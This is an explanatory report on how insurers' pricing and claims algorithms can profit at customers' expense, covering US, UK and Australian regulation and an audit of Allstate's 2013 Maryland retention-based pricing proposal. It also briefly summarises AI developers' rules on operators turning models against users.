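# When an insurer's algorithm works against its customers: how regulators detected it and what constrained it

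## Insurance, its regulators and the conflict between insurer and customer

Insurance is a contract in which a customer pays a known sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen. In any given year most customers have no loss, and their premiums pay for the people who do. The insurer can afford this promise because it sells the same contract to many customers. It can't predict which drivers will crash, but if it insures a hundred thousand of them, it can predict the total cost of their claims fairly well.

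Insurers now leave much of their pricing and claims work to algorithms. An algorithm may set the price of a car policy, score a customer's driving from data sent by a phone or the car, or estimate what an injury claim is worth. It can do exactly what the insurer wants and still leave the customer worse off.

### What a premium pays for

To set a premium, an insurer starts with expected claims, the chance of each kind of loss multiplied by its average cost. Suppose that one in twenty drivers of a certain age, with a certain car and address, makes a claim each year, and that the average claim costs $10,000. Expected claims are then $500 per driver. The insurer adds its expenses, say $150 for commission, staff and claims handling, and a profit margin of $35, which brings the premium to $685. A price built this way, with a profit margin that doesn't depend on how much the customer would be willing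 to pay, is a risk-based price.

An insurer starts from a base rate and multiplies it by factors for age, territory, make of car and so on. Two people who match on every factor have the same risk profile and expected cost, but they may pay different prices. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators work together, studied this difference because of price optimization, the practice of setting prices partly by how likely each customer is to accept them. The NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) distinguishes the rate, an estimate of future costs, from the price, which also reflects management's decisions about marketing and competition. Insurers had always considered how close to the cost-based rate they could charge without losing too many customers. They used to decide this by judgment, for a whole territory at a time.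 Data mining and statistical models have let them make the same adjustment for much smaller groups, and perhaps eventually for individuals.

A car or home policy usually runs for six months or a year. At renewal the insurer offers a new price, and the customer accepts it, leaves, or does nothing, which often counts as accepting. A claim is a request for payment after a loss. The insurer checks whether the policy covers the loss, values it, and pays or refuses. In health insurance, the insurer may make this decision before treatment, in a process called prior authorization. Some claimants are not the insurer's customers. For example, a pedestrian hit by an insured driver claims against the driver's insurer.

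### Shared and opposed interests

Insurers and their customers share some interests. Both benefit when a driver avoids a crash, because the driver isn't injured and the insurer has no claim to pay. Fraud harms both, since the insurer pays for a staged collision first and honest policyholders pay later through their premiums. Customers also need their insurer to stay solvent, so a price too low to cover claims eventually harms them.

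Even when insurer and customer agree on a goal, they can still conflict over who gets the saving. If safer driving cuts expected claims by $50 while the premium stays fixed, the insurer keeps the $50. Drivers get any of it only when the insurer lowers its prices, usually because of competition or regulation. Fighting fraud creates a similar conflict, because a system that flags more false claims will probably also delay some honest ones.

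The insurer and the customer have opposing interests over the margin. If the insurer in the example charges a driver $760 instead of $685, and the driver stays, the insurer gains $75 at the driver's expense with no change in risk. An insurer that settles a $10,000 loss for $9,000 likewise keeps the difference. Insurers also earn income by delaying payment, because they invest premiums until they have to pay them out, and a claimant who is short of money may accept a lower offer to get paid sooner. Fear of lawsuits, regulators and a bad reputation keeps insurers from pushing these advantages as far as they otherwise would. That restraint is likely to weaken once a model can identify the customers who will not leave and the claimants who will settle.

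### When the system works and the customer loses

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish between direct and social alignment in AI systems. A system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the entity that creates, runs and controls it, regardless of the effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

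Two of their examples show the difference. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves out race because he wants it to be free of racial bias. The program picks up correlates of race, such as names and addresses, and produces biased decisions anyway. It doesn't do what Ted wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and keeps using it. The model does what Mark wanted, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a further version Mark is dismayed by the polarization, and Korinek and Balwit treat that case under direct alignment. The two versions of Mark's case involve the same software and differ only in what he wanted.

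Operator-customer misalignment is the insurance form of Mark's first case. It exists when a system achieves its objective by leaving an affected person worse off than a fair benchmark would. The objective is the quantity that the operator, usually an insurer, built or tuned the system to raise or lower. An affected person is anyone whose price, cover or payment the system decides, including a patient awaiting treatment or a pedestrian who never bought a policy. The natural benchmark is the risk-based price for pricing and, for claims, the sum that the policy and the facts of the loss support. The definition needs some benchmark because every customer would rather pay less and every claimant would rather receive more, and wanting this doesn't show that anything is wrong.

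Korinek and Balwit's scheme does not fit this case perfectly. They explain social misalignment largely through externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. The pedestrian is an outsider, but the policyholder is a party to the contract. An economist could add that the extra $75 is a transfer that destroys nothing, and an insurer could add that high margins on some customers pay for low prices to others. Neither point answers the complaint, because it matters who pays and why, but both show that calling the $75 a harm requires a norm about fair prices. Korinek and Balwit concede that their ideal, a full accounting of everyone's welfare, is out of reach in practice, so they look to social norms, laws and markets instead. Insurance law contains a fairly specific norm about fair prices.

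The distinction also affects who will look for the fault. Ted wants to find the bias in his program, and better data and more testing would help him. An insurer whose model correctly identifies loyal customers and charges them more sees nothing to fix, and a more accurate model would only help it target the overcharge more precisely.

An error that happens to favour the operator falls between these two cases. Suppose a program mistakenly undervalues some wrecked cars and overvalues others. The insurer sees the overpayments in its accounts and fixes them, but learns of the underpayments only if claimants complain. After a few years, most of the remaining errors may favour the insurer, although nobody chose them. An investigator who sees only the low payments cannot tell whether they result from design or neglect, and also needs evidence of what the program was meant to achieve.

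Developers of general-purpose language models have begun to write rules for the same conflict, since a business may put such a model between itself and its customers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, allows an operator to restrict or adjust what Claude does for users but not to turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can go elsewhere. It should not deceive them in ways that could do real harm, manipulate them with tricks such as false urgency, or help to break consumer protection law at their expense. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Its *Model Spec* (2025) rules out, in every deployment, the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation"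 or for undermining human autonomy, and otherwise gives developers broad latitude. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization of these rules around five values. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the versions and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking fundamentally the same. Anthropic's protections are strongest for a person in conversation with the model. If an insurer runs claims through an automated pipeline, there may be no user, and the claimant becomes a third party. Claude should consider a third party's wellbeing but does not act on their behalf. Neither company's document covers conventional statistical pricing models.

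### Why competition may not remove the conflict

OpenAI justified giving developers latitude by trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market." Insurers can make a similar argument, and it is partly right, because a driver who collects five quotes gives each company a good reason to keep its margin small. But several features of insurance weaken this effect.

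Many customers have to buy insurance. The United Kingdom and nearly every US state require drivers to carry liability cover or, in a few places, to prove that they could pay for the damage themselves. Mortgage lenders generally require home insurance. These customers can change insurer but cannot easily go without insurance, so a price rise across the whole market drives few of them away. Many Americans also have their health insurer chosen by their employer.

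Inertia matters more for prices at renewal. The NAIC paper cites a Deloitte survey in which only 18% of drivers shopped for car insurance every year and 58% did so rarely or never. It is less clear whether low-income drivers shop less. Consumer advocates argued that they do and would therefore pay more under price optimization. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, replied with a poll in which 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices at their most recent purchase, against 61% of those above $100,000. The Insurance Research Council found the opposite pattern when it asked who had shopped in the previous twelve months. The share rose from 21% of households with incomes below $20,000 to 26% of those at $100,000 or more. Both results can be true, since a person may compare prices when buying a policy and then keep it for years. The income gaps are modest,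 and at every income level roughly three in four households had not shopped in the past year, which gives insurers plenty of room to raise prices at renewal.

Customers also cannot see the formula. A renewal notice gives a single price without showing whether an increase reflects a worse risk or a prediction that the customer will put up with it. Other quotes show whether a cheaper policy exists, but not why this one costs more. Regulators see more than customers do, but the NAIC acknowledged in 2015 that regulators lacked the data to independently evaluate most insurers' models and had to rely on insurers for complete and accurate information. State regulators had received few filings that identified price optimization, possibly because insurers did not clearly disclose it or because they used it outside the rating plans they filed.

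People buy insurance before they know how the insurer will handle a claim, and someone whose car is already wrecked cannot take that loss to a different insurer. They can leave afterwards, but most people claim so seldom that word of poor treatment spreads slowly. A pedestrian injured by an insured driver is not the insurer's customer and has no business to withdraw. Competition may make matters worse, because an insurer that pays out less can charge less, and shoppers can compare quotes far more easily than payouts.

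### The legal standards and who enforces them

In the United States, the states are the main regulators of insurance, an arrangement that Congress confirmed in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Each state has its own insurance department, usually led by a commissioner. A company that sells car insurance in forty states therefore deals with forty regulators. In each state that requires one, it submits a rate filing, which shows how it calculates its prices. Some states must approve rates before the insurer can use them, while others let it file the rates and start charging them.

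The chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the US territories coordinate through the NAIC, where they draft model laws, pool data and agree on guidance. But the NAIC is not a national regulator, and its model laws bind insurers only in states that adopt them. The 2015 white paper left each state to decide how far insurers' prices could depart from cost.

Even so, almost every state applies the same central standard to prices, which is that rates for personal insurance, such as car and home policies, must not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". The NAIC noted exceptions in Illinois, which applied the requirement only to workers' compensation and medical liability, and Kentucky, which applied it only where the market was not competitive. Broadly, a rate is excessive if it is unreasonably high for the cover, and inadequate if it is too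 low to pay the claims.

"Unfairly discriminatory" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Two of the NAIC's model laws apply the term to price differences that, allowing for "practical limitations", fail to "reflect equitably" the differences in customers' expected claims and expenses. Charging a 19-year-old more than a 45-year-old can satisfy this test if 19-year-olds cost more to insure, but the test appears to forbid charging one driver $685 and another $760 when their expected costs are the same. This part of the standard matters most for algorithmic pricing, because an insurer could raise prices for customers who never shop around, cut them for customers who do, and leave its average premium unchanged, so that its prices didn't look excessive in total.

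The wording leaves room for argument because "equitably" and "practical limitations" are vague, and the cost of insuring someone is itself an estimate. The NAIC accepted that some judgment will always affect rates, and that two customers with the same risk might temporarily pay different premiums while an insurer phases in a large change. It still recommended that customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage.

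Claims handling is governed by a separate body of law. Most states have statutes, modelled on the NAIC's Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act, that prohibit conduct such as misrepresenting what a policy covers, ignoring a claimant's letters, or failing to attempt a prompt and fair settlement once liability is reasonably clear. The model act covers conscious disregard of the rules and conduct frequent enough to amount to a general business practice, so a single low offer is unlikely to violate it. Courts in many states also let policyholders sue an insurer that handles their claim in bad faith. Claimants who are not the insurer's customers usually have weaker rights.

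The United Kingdom has a single national conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which has made and enforced the rules on how financial firms treat their customers since 2013. The Prudential Regulation Authority supervises insurers' solvency. The FCA's rules require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. British insurers do not file their rates for approval, but the FCA can demand data from firms across the market and write rules that bind all of them. UK law has no general principle that customers with equal risks must pay equal prices, so the FCA had to write a new rule to stop insurers from charging loyal customers more, whereas American commissioners could argue that the practice was already illegal.

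## Establishing what a pricing system maximizes

An examiner has to learn what an insurer's pricing software maximizes to tell whether a higher price reflects a worse risk or only a customer's reluctance to leave.

### How an optimizer arrives at a price

A typical system has three parts. A risk model estimates the customer's expected claims, and with expenses added these make up the expected cost, c. A retention model, which an insurer fits to records of past renewals, estimates the probability r(p) that the customer will renew at price p. An optimizer then searches for the price with the highest expected profit, which is the margin on a renewal multiplied by the chance of getting one:

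expected profit = r(p) × (p − c)

Raising the price by $1 has two effects. The insurer collects an extra $1 if the customer stays, which is worth r(p) on average. But the customer also becomes slightly more likely to leave, and a departure costs the insurer the whole margin, p − c. If r′(p) is the slope of the renewal curve, which is negative because higher prices drive people away, the expected loss is −r′(p) × (p − c). At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, so the optimal markup is:

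p − c = −r(p) / r′(p)

The numerator is the customer's chance of staying, and the denominator is how fast that chance falls as the price rises. For someone who tolerates price rises, the denominator is small, so the markup is large. The risk model affects the price only through c, so any difference in price between two customers with the same c comes entirely from the retention model.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Two customers each cost $400 a year to insure, but only one shops around. Suppose the probability of renewal at price p is r = 1/(1 + exp(b(p − k))), where k is the price at which a customer is as likely to leave as to stay, and b sets how sharply the probability falls around that price. The markup formula then simplifies to 1/(b(1 − r)).

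| Illustrative customer | Shops around | Does not shop around |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, c | $400 | $400 |
| b | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| k | $550 | $700 |
| Optimal price | about $528 | about $656 |
| Markup | about $128 | about $256 |
| Probability of renewal | about 0.61 | about 0.61 |
| Expected profit | about $78 | about $156 |

The second customer pays twice the markup for the same cover and risk. At $528, this customer would renew with a probability of about 0.85, and the insurer would expect a profit of $108. At $656, the customer is less likely to renew, but the expected profit rises to $156. Both customers are equally likely to renew at the prices they are charged, so an auditor who compared only their renewal rates would miss the difference in markup.

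Insurers often set a minimum for total renewals because they don't want to shrink. Suppose the insurer in the example requires an average renewal rate of at least 70%. The optimizer then treats each renewal as worth about $80 more than its margin, which has the same effect on prices as cutting c by $80. The optimal prices fall to about $501 and $627, so both customers benefit. But the gap between the prices narrows only from $128 to $126, so a retention target does little to make treatment more equal.

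### Published versions

The same formula appears in work by researchers at the French insurer AXA. In *OptiGrad*, Grari and Detyniecki (2024) multiply each customer's estimated risk by a coefficient and choose the coefficients that maximize total margin, weighted by each customer's probability of buying. Each coefficient must stay between a minimum and a maximum, and the average probability of buying can't fall below a set level. They say the coefficient limits are partly meant to protect "vulnerable segments", meaning customers with low price elasticity, whose likelihood of buying falls little as the price rises. Without those limits, maximizing margin would give these customers the largest markups.

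Grari and Detyniecki also warn that making the risk model fair does not make the final price fair. In their experiment, raising the share of customers who bought increased bias against some sensitive groups. They describe a common practice called indirect ratebook optimization, in which an insurer calculates the best price for each individual, then builds a table of rating factors that roughly reproduces those prices. An American regulator who receives only the finished table could easily mistake it for an ordinary risk-based one.

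The price an insurer charges today also affects whether the customer renews next year. *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry* (Krasheninnikova et al., 2019) treated renewal pricing as a series of decisions and used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which choices earn the most over time by observing their results. It used data from the insurance division of the Spanish bank BBVA to test one version that maximized revenue alone and another that also had to keep retention above a threshold. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) optimized earnings over several years while capping customer losses in each year. The best plan had slightly lower price changes at first and much higher profits later. An optimizer can thus arrive at something like price walking, which means raising a customer's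 price at each renewal, without anyone programming it to penalize loyalty.

These methods depend on a good estimate of how customers respond to prices, and past data can mislead because insurers never offered most customers most prices. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a way around this. The insurer first runs an experiment in which it varies prices at random with known probabilities. It can then estimate what any new pricing rule would have earned by giving more weight to results that were unlikely in the experiment. If a customer had a one in four chance of getting a 5% increase, got it, and would also get it under the new rule, that customer's revenue counts four times. The basic method ignores customers whose experimental price differs from the new rule's, which wastes data, so Günther and colleagues also use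 results from nearby prices.

The test used simulated travel insurance, so it is not evidence of what insurers do. But the method creates a problem for regulators, because a firm that sets prices this way may have no separate retention model and could truthfully say so while charging more to customers who tolerate higher prices.

### What insurers have used

Much of the American debate started with a 2013 survey by Earnix, a vendor of pricing software, of 73 executives and pricing professionals at car insurers in the United States and Canada. The Consumer Federation of America's *Price Optimization and Earnix Presentation* (2014), a letter to regulators, quotes the survey's main result, that 45% of companies with more than $1 billion in premiums already optimized their prices, another 29% planned to do so soon, and only 3% had no plans to. Earnix's press release, *Insurance Companies are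 Increasingly Using Advanced Analytics to Better Understand Customers*, adds that 48% of these large companies modelled how demand in each customer segment would respond to a rate change, while 62% of smaller insurers assumed that demand wouldn't change at all.

An earlier letter from the Consumer Federation put the share among smaller companies at 12%, so the 45% doesn't describe all insurers, though people often repeat it as if it did. Earnix also had a reason to make its product look popular, and it defined price optimization as any use of algorithms to choose rating factors that meet business goals, with or without price elasticity. NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, maintains that the practice is not widespread. Earnix and NAMIC could both be right, because there are many small insurers and a few large ones can cover a great many drivers.

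British evidence is much better because the FCA collected data directly from insurers. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), the interim report of its study of home and motor insurance, found that only one firm in its sample applied a uniform margin to all its business. Most others used retention models at renewal and similar conversion models for new customers. Many combined these into an estimate of each customer's lifetime value, which included future renewals and sales of extras. They could then sell the first year's policy below cost and recover the loss later. Many firms kept raising the margin after they had recovered the loss.

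To keep the models current, firms made small changes to their prices and watched how many customers bought or renewed. The models also used customer information, and the number of factors in a firm's pricing models ranged from under 50 to over 400. Some factors plainly bear on risk, such as whether a home has a smoke detector. Others possibly don't, including where a home insurance customer shops, what browser they use and what time of day they buy. A few firms used automatic renewal as a sign of willingness to pay, and at least one charged higher margins to customers who had it.

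ASIC's *Second Further Amended Concise Statement* (2025) describes one company's system in more detail. It sets out the Australian Securities and Investments Commission's court claims against two subsidiaries of Insurance Australia Group (IAG), Australia's largest general insurer. ASIC alleges that a "Demand Model" predicted how likely each customer was to renew at different premiums, and that a process called renewal optimisation gave larger relative increases to customers who were more likely to accept them. The subsidiaries then applied the loyalty discounts they had advertised. For two brands, the model's inputs included how long customers had held their policies and the size of their loyalty discount, so the insurer could, in principle, recover part of the discount by raising the starting price. ASIC also alleges that neither subsidiary knew whether, or by how much, these inputs affected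 individual premiums.

IAG denies misleading anyone. In a reply quoted in The Motley Fool's *IAG share price takes a hit amid corporate watchdog action* (2023), it said both companies had kept their loyalty promises. The hearing on liability ended on May 1, 2026, and the judge has reserved judgment, according to later updates to ASIC's announcement of the case (2023).

Recent vendor material shows what insurers can buy, but not how many have bought it. Earnix advertises AI pricing that analyzes customer behaviour alongside risk and can adjust prices in real time. Kumo's *Pricing Optimization*, a sales page for AI prediction software, advertises predictions of "the exact rate increase each policyholder will tolerate before switching". Kumo suggests using such predictions as an input to the conventional rate structure in an American rate filing. In its example, a customer with competing offers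 gets a 3% increase and one with few alternatives gets 8%. The profit shown for each customer is the extra premium, with no deduction for the chance that the customer leaves. The customer with the 8% increase also has much higher claims relative to premium, so risk might justify part of that increase.

### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that pricing has never been purely a calculation. NAMIC points out that loss forecasts are imprecise and that insurers have always used business judgment as well, under names such as rate smoothing and rate capping. Regulators generally allowed this as long as the adjusted rate stayed within a reasonable range of the cost estimate. In a 2014 presentation to regulators, Earnix said that optimized rating factors typically stay within the margin of error of the cost estimates.

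This is a fair description of the past but a weak defence of elasticity pricing. If an insurer can't tell whether a customer will cost $380 or $420, either figure may be reasonable. But that uncertainty doesn't justify choosing between them based on the customer's tolerance for price rises, using $420 for people who never shop around and $380 for people who do.

Small adjustments also compound when rating factors are multiplied together. In a Consumer Federation example, a hypothetical young driver's premium was the product of a $500 base rate and eight such factors. Raising seven of them by between 2% and a little over 6% each increased the premium by 24.9%, or about $300. The example assumes that every adjustment goes against the same driver, which won't be true of most customers. But that pattern would serve the goal of an optimizer that looks for customers who will stay, whereas a manager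 adjusting one territory at a time has no reason to produce it.

Insurers' own representatives have conceded part of the argument. In the Actuarial Review's *Price Optimization and the Descending Confusion*, David Snyder of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America agreed that setting prices by elasticity of demand "is inappropriate and regulators should focus on it", though he worried that broad definitions would also cover acceptable practices. NAMIC likewise supports measures to ensure that people in the same risk class are treated alike, but this means little if a class contains only one customer. Ben Newton, an actuary interviewed for the same article, noted that rates must be sound in total, so an increase for one customer has to be offset by a decrease for another. This answers the charge that rates are excessive, but rates that are sound in total can still discriminate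 unfairly between customers.

The other defence is that discounts help people who shop around, and the FCA took it seriously. In theory, charging different prices can strengthen competition, because firms can offer low prices to their rivals' customers. It can also weaken competition if the high prices fall on people who don't realize they are getting a bad deal and so don't look for a better one. Which effect is larger depends on why some customers pay more.

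The FCA found no sign that customers paid higher margins if switching was more costly for them. Some home insurance customers seemed willing to pay more for a brand they trusted. But customers who knew less about how the market worked paid margins 6 percentage points higher in home insurance and 1 point higher in motor. The motor difference is small, and the FCA measured awareness from survey answers. Still, more than half of customers in each market fell into the less aware group.

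If competition worked well, insurers would offer these profitable customers bigger first-year discounts to win their business. The FCA's initial analysis found little evidence of this. Less aware customers paid about the same margins as more aware customers when they joined, and higher margins later.

People who shopped around often did get a good deal, so the insurers' claim is partly true. But shopping around took time and effort, which the FCA valued at about £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor. Firms also spent an estimated £2.3 billion a year attracting new business, which customers as a whole paid for. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*, which summarizes the final findings of September 2020, adds that firms did not always offer regular switchers their lowest prices. Insurers that price using a lifetime value model have a reason not to, because they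 never recover the discount from a customer who leaves after a year. The FCA later barred insurers from quoting renewing customers more than equivalent new ones.

### What an examiner should ask

To establish what a pricing system maximizes, an examiner should ask for the formula and the settings from actual runs, because descriptions of the system change with the audience. In its 2013 survey, Earnix gave "maximizing profitability while achieving X% of policy growth" as an example of what price optimization does. A year later, its North American general manager told regulators it was a misconception that profit maximization was the point in the US insurance market. The Consumer Federation, which collected these statements, was campaigning for a ban, but both statements are Earnix's own. The examiner also needs to know what the insurer counts as profit, because including future renewals and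 add-on sales can change who gets a discount. Newer methods don't need a retention model, so the examiner should also ask whether the insurer has varied prices to see how customers respond.

Objectives other than profit deserve the same attention. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (2024) describes a system designed to achieve a desired mix of customers, defined by characteristics such as age, location and occupation. A firm could deny that it maximizes profit from each person and still use prices to attract some groups and deter others.

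An examiner needs to know what limits the insurer places on the result and how many customers they affect. Some limits protect customers, and the FCA found caps on margins and firms that stopped optimizing prices for customers over a certain age. But a limit can also cause harm that an examiner would miss by looking only at the objective. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Insurance Australia Limited* (2023), a separate case against one of the IAG subsidiaries, the problem was a "Cupping Mechanism" that restricted how far a renewal premium could fall after discounts. As a result, customers did not receive in full the loyalty and no-claims discounts they had earned. ASIC's *IAL penalised $40 million over pricing discount failures* (2023) reported that the insurer paid a A$40 million penalty over representations to more than 600,000 customers.

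Some inputs may affect the price without helping to predict claims or expenses. Time with the company, automatic renewal and browser type are obvious ones to check. A list of such inputs is not enough, because an input such as age may predict both claims and who will stay. The insurer should therefore price its whole book of customers twice, once as usual and once with every customer given the same renewal curve. Any change in the relative prices of customers with equal costs shows the effect of predicted willingness to pay. This test would also show what ASIC alleges the IAG subsidiaries never found out about their own system. The comparison has to use the price that customers finally pay, because an insurer may adjust prices outside its filed rates, for example through its choice of which product to offer.

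Finally, the examiner can check whether customers with equal risk and cost get different prices. This means grouping customers by the insurer's own estimate of c and comparing what they pay, first by how long they have been customers and then by predicted likelihood of renewal. Some gaps have a harmless cause, such as a large rate change phased in over several years. Those gaps should shrink at each renewal, whereas gaps caused by price walking tend to grow. The comparison requires individual customer records, which insurers rarely publish, but a rate filing sometimes contains enough of them for outsiders to try it, as journalists did with Allstate's proposed retention model in Maryland.

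## Testing a pricing algorithm from customer records: Allstate in Maryland

In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the United States, asked Maryland's insurance regulator to approve a new way of setting prices. It had built a new loss model to predict the cost of each customer's claims, and by that model nearly all of its roughly 93,000 Maryland customers were paying the wrong price. Allstate proposed to move each customer's price only part of the way to the corrected one, by an amount that depended partly on a retention model.

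In January 2014, after the regulator asked for details, Allstate explained how it had arrived at the figures in a table covering 92,792 policies. The table gave three six-month prices for each policy. The current premium was what the customer already paid, the indicated premium was the price the new loss model produced, and the selected premium was what Allstate proposed to charge. Maryland rejected the plan that May. The Markup, a news organization that covers technology, and Consumer Reports (2020) later analyzed the table, which anyone could download from a public database.

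### How the plan set each price

Allstate added one step to its existing formula, a multiplier that it called Complementary Group Rating:

factor = (selected premium − fixed expenses) / premium under the existing plan, before fixed expenses

Suppose the existing plan produces $800 plus $50 of fixed expenses, and Allstate has selected a price of $890. The factor is then (890 − 50)/800, or 1.05. Allstate chose the price first and worked out the factor that would produce it, whereas an insurer normally estimates a rating factor from claims and then calculates the price.

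Allstate looked up a customer's factor using the territory, the oldest driver's gender and exact date of birth, and the years spent with a previous insurer. In a letter to Colorado's regulator, Allstate (2016) called the choice of these four characteristics "somewhat arbitrary". It used them in place of the policy number, which its computer systems couldn't use for the lookup. Checking whether date of birth predicts claims would therefore not have shown an examiner why a customer got a particular factor.

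In Maryland, Allstate said the selected premium came from an "iterative process" that took account of customer disruption and business considerations. According to the Colorado letter, each price had to lie between the current and indicated premiums and could change by no more than 20%. Total premium had to stay the same unless Allstate filed for an overall change. Of the sets of prices that met these conditions, the system chose the one expected to keep the most vehicles insured. Allstate listed the inputs to the Maryland retention models in an attachment to its *Loss Model Variable List*. They included the current premium, the expected change, the three previous changes and the number of times the customer had renewed.

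### From regression to decision tree

The Markup began with a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the current and indicated premiums that comes closest to the proposed premium. If Allstate had charged only for risk, the weight on the indicated premium would have been 1 and the weight on the current premium 0. The actual weights were 0.12 on the indicated premium and 0.94 on the current premium. Between two customers with the same indicated premium, an extra dollar in the current premium went with an extra 94 cents in the proposed one.

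The regression explained 99.4% of the variation in proposed premiums. Any gradual transition would produce a similar result, because small price changes leave premiums close to where they started, and an auditor who stopped there might have seen only a slow, even adjustment. The Markup then plotted the residuals, the differences between the proposed premiums and the regression's estimates, and found a separate cluster of customers with increases above 9.5%.

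About 52.5% of the policies would have had a small price reduction or no change, and 45.5% would have had an increase of up to about 5%. The remaining 2%, or 1,831 policies, would have had increases of between 9.5% and 20%.

To find what separated the groups, The Markup fitted a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree could use the current premium, its difference from the indicated premium, the oldest driver's age and gender, years with a previous insurer, and the income and racial make-up of the zip code. The Markup built it on 80% of the policies, allowed three levels of questions, and tested it on the remaining 18,544. The tree put 99.69% of them in the right group.

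That figure is less impressive than it looks. Prices could move only toward the indicated premium, so telling reductions from increases was easy. Large increases were so rare that a tree that missed every one would still have scored nearly 98%. The tree's results on large increases are better evidence, because it found 356 of the 366 in the test data with only 7 false alarms.

The large increases followed a simple rule for a system with dozens of inputs. Nobody paying less than $1,883.97 for six months would have had a large increase. Of the customers who paid more than that and had an indicated increase of at least $381, about nine in ten would have had a large increase. Premiums for the other 200 would have risen by only about 5%, and most of those customers were paying within $100 of the cutoff. These exceptions near the cutoff suggest that $1,883.97 is a pattern in the algorithm's output,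 and that nobody at Allstate set it as a threshold.

### Comparing proposed prices with the risk price

An auditor can compare customers by the share of the gap that Allstate proposed to close:

share closed = (proposed − current) / (indicated − current)

Here is that share for five customers whose prices The Markup published:

| Customer | Current | Indicated | Proposed | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
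| Man, 32, Prince George's County | $2,617 | about $3,185 | $3,140 | 92% |
| Man, 32, Prince George's County | $814 | about $992 | $854 | 22% |
| Woman, 42, Baltimore County | $3,611 | about $4,776 | about $4,317 | 61% |
| Woman, 42, Baltimore County | $1,885 | about $3,052 | about $1,971 | 7% |
| Customer owed a reduction | $6,150 | $1,796 | $6,144 | 0.1% |

The two men were due almost the same percentage increase, 21.7% and 21.8%. The more expensive policy would have gone up by 20%, or $522.45, and the other by 4.8%, or $39.17. A phase-in that limited everyone to the same percentage, or closed the same share of every gap, would have given them almost the same percentage increase.

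The first man would still have paid 99% of his risk price, so by Allstate's own estimate he was not overcharged. His complaint is that the other man would have paid only 86% of his risk price. The customers who were owed reductions had a stronger grievance than the big spenders on what The Markup called a "suckers list", and there were far more of them. Under the new model, more than half of all customers were paying more than their risk price, by an average of $218.47. Allstate proposed to cut their premiums by an average of $2.46, and no one's by more than half a percent. Over the first six months the missing reductions came to more than $10.5 million.

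Customers aged 63 and over were especially likely to be owed a reduction. Men, people aged 41 to 62, and residents of zip codes that were at least 75% nonwhite were overrepresented among customers with the large increases. These are simple comparisons of proportions, so they don't show whether age, sex or neighbourhood mattered after accounting for the current premium. Customers aged 41 to 62, for instance, already had the highest median premium.

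### Allstate's defence

Allstate told several states that the method changed how much each customer paid without raising the total. The Maryland figures don't seem to fit this. Reductions averaging $2.46 for 48,700 customers add up to about $120,000. The large increases alone add up to more than $327,000, since each was at least 9.5% of a premium of at least $1,883.97. Allstate may have been seeking an overall rate rise in the same filing, which would explain the difference, but its existing customers as a group would still have paid more.

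A rate change can discriminate unfairly even if it leaves total premiums unchanged. In Louisiana, Allstate (2015) proposed a change that would have left the statewide average premium the same. Of the customers with an indicated increase of 20% to 25%, 8,383 would have had their premiums raised by 5% or less and 1,879 by between 15% and 20%.

The company also argued that it used only permitted variables. In Georgia, Allstate (2019) promised that every variable behind the factor would comply with state law, and denied that it was looking for the largest increase each customer would tolerate. But a state's permission to use a variable to predict claims doesn't necessarily extend to using it to predict loyalty. When Louisiana's regulator asked about customers who differ only in how much they shop around, Allstate answered with an example of two customers who differed only in territory and were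 both due an increase. It conceded that the "less elastic customer" might get the larger increase. Rich Piazza, the state's chief actuary, told The Markup that basing an increase on the chance of a customer leaving is "not cost-based".

A company spokesperson said the Maryland plan aimed to "minimize customer disruption". That goal justifies phasing in increases and even delaying some reductions, because an insurer that limits increases must also limit reductions or lose income. It doesn't explain why the customers with the highest bills should get the largest increases. A phase-in also doesn't require a retention model. When some other states objected, Allstate removed the retention models and moved prices toward the indicated level uniformly.

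It's also doubtful that the plan was a transition. Allstate told Colorado that nothing in the process would force a price to reach the indicated level, then or later. It showed that the latest update had moved average prices in Colorado closer to that level, but this didn't guarantee that a particular customer who was owed a reduction would get it.

Allstate's technical argument was that any price between a customer's current and indicated premiums is actuarially sound, because a sound method produced both premiums. Under this argument, any price from $1,796 to $6,150 would be sound for the customer paying $6,150. The insurer would have a wider range of prices to choose from when the old premium was further from the indicated one.

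Allstate (2014) assured Michigan's regulator that customers with identical risks would always pay the same premium. Two years later it told Colorado's regulator that it had yet to find two policies in any state with identical risk characteristics, so the assurance protected nobody. An auditor can still compare customers whose characteristics differ by using the indicated premium, which condenses dozens of characteristics into one estimate of cost.

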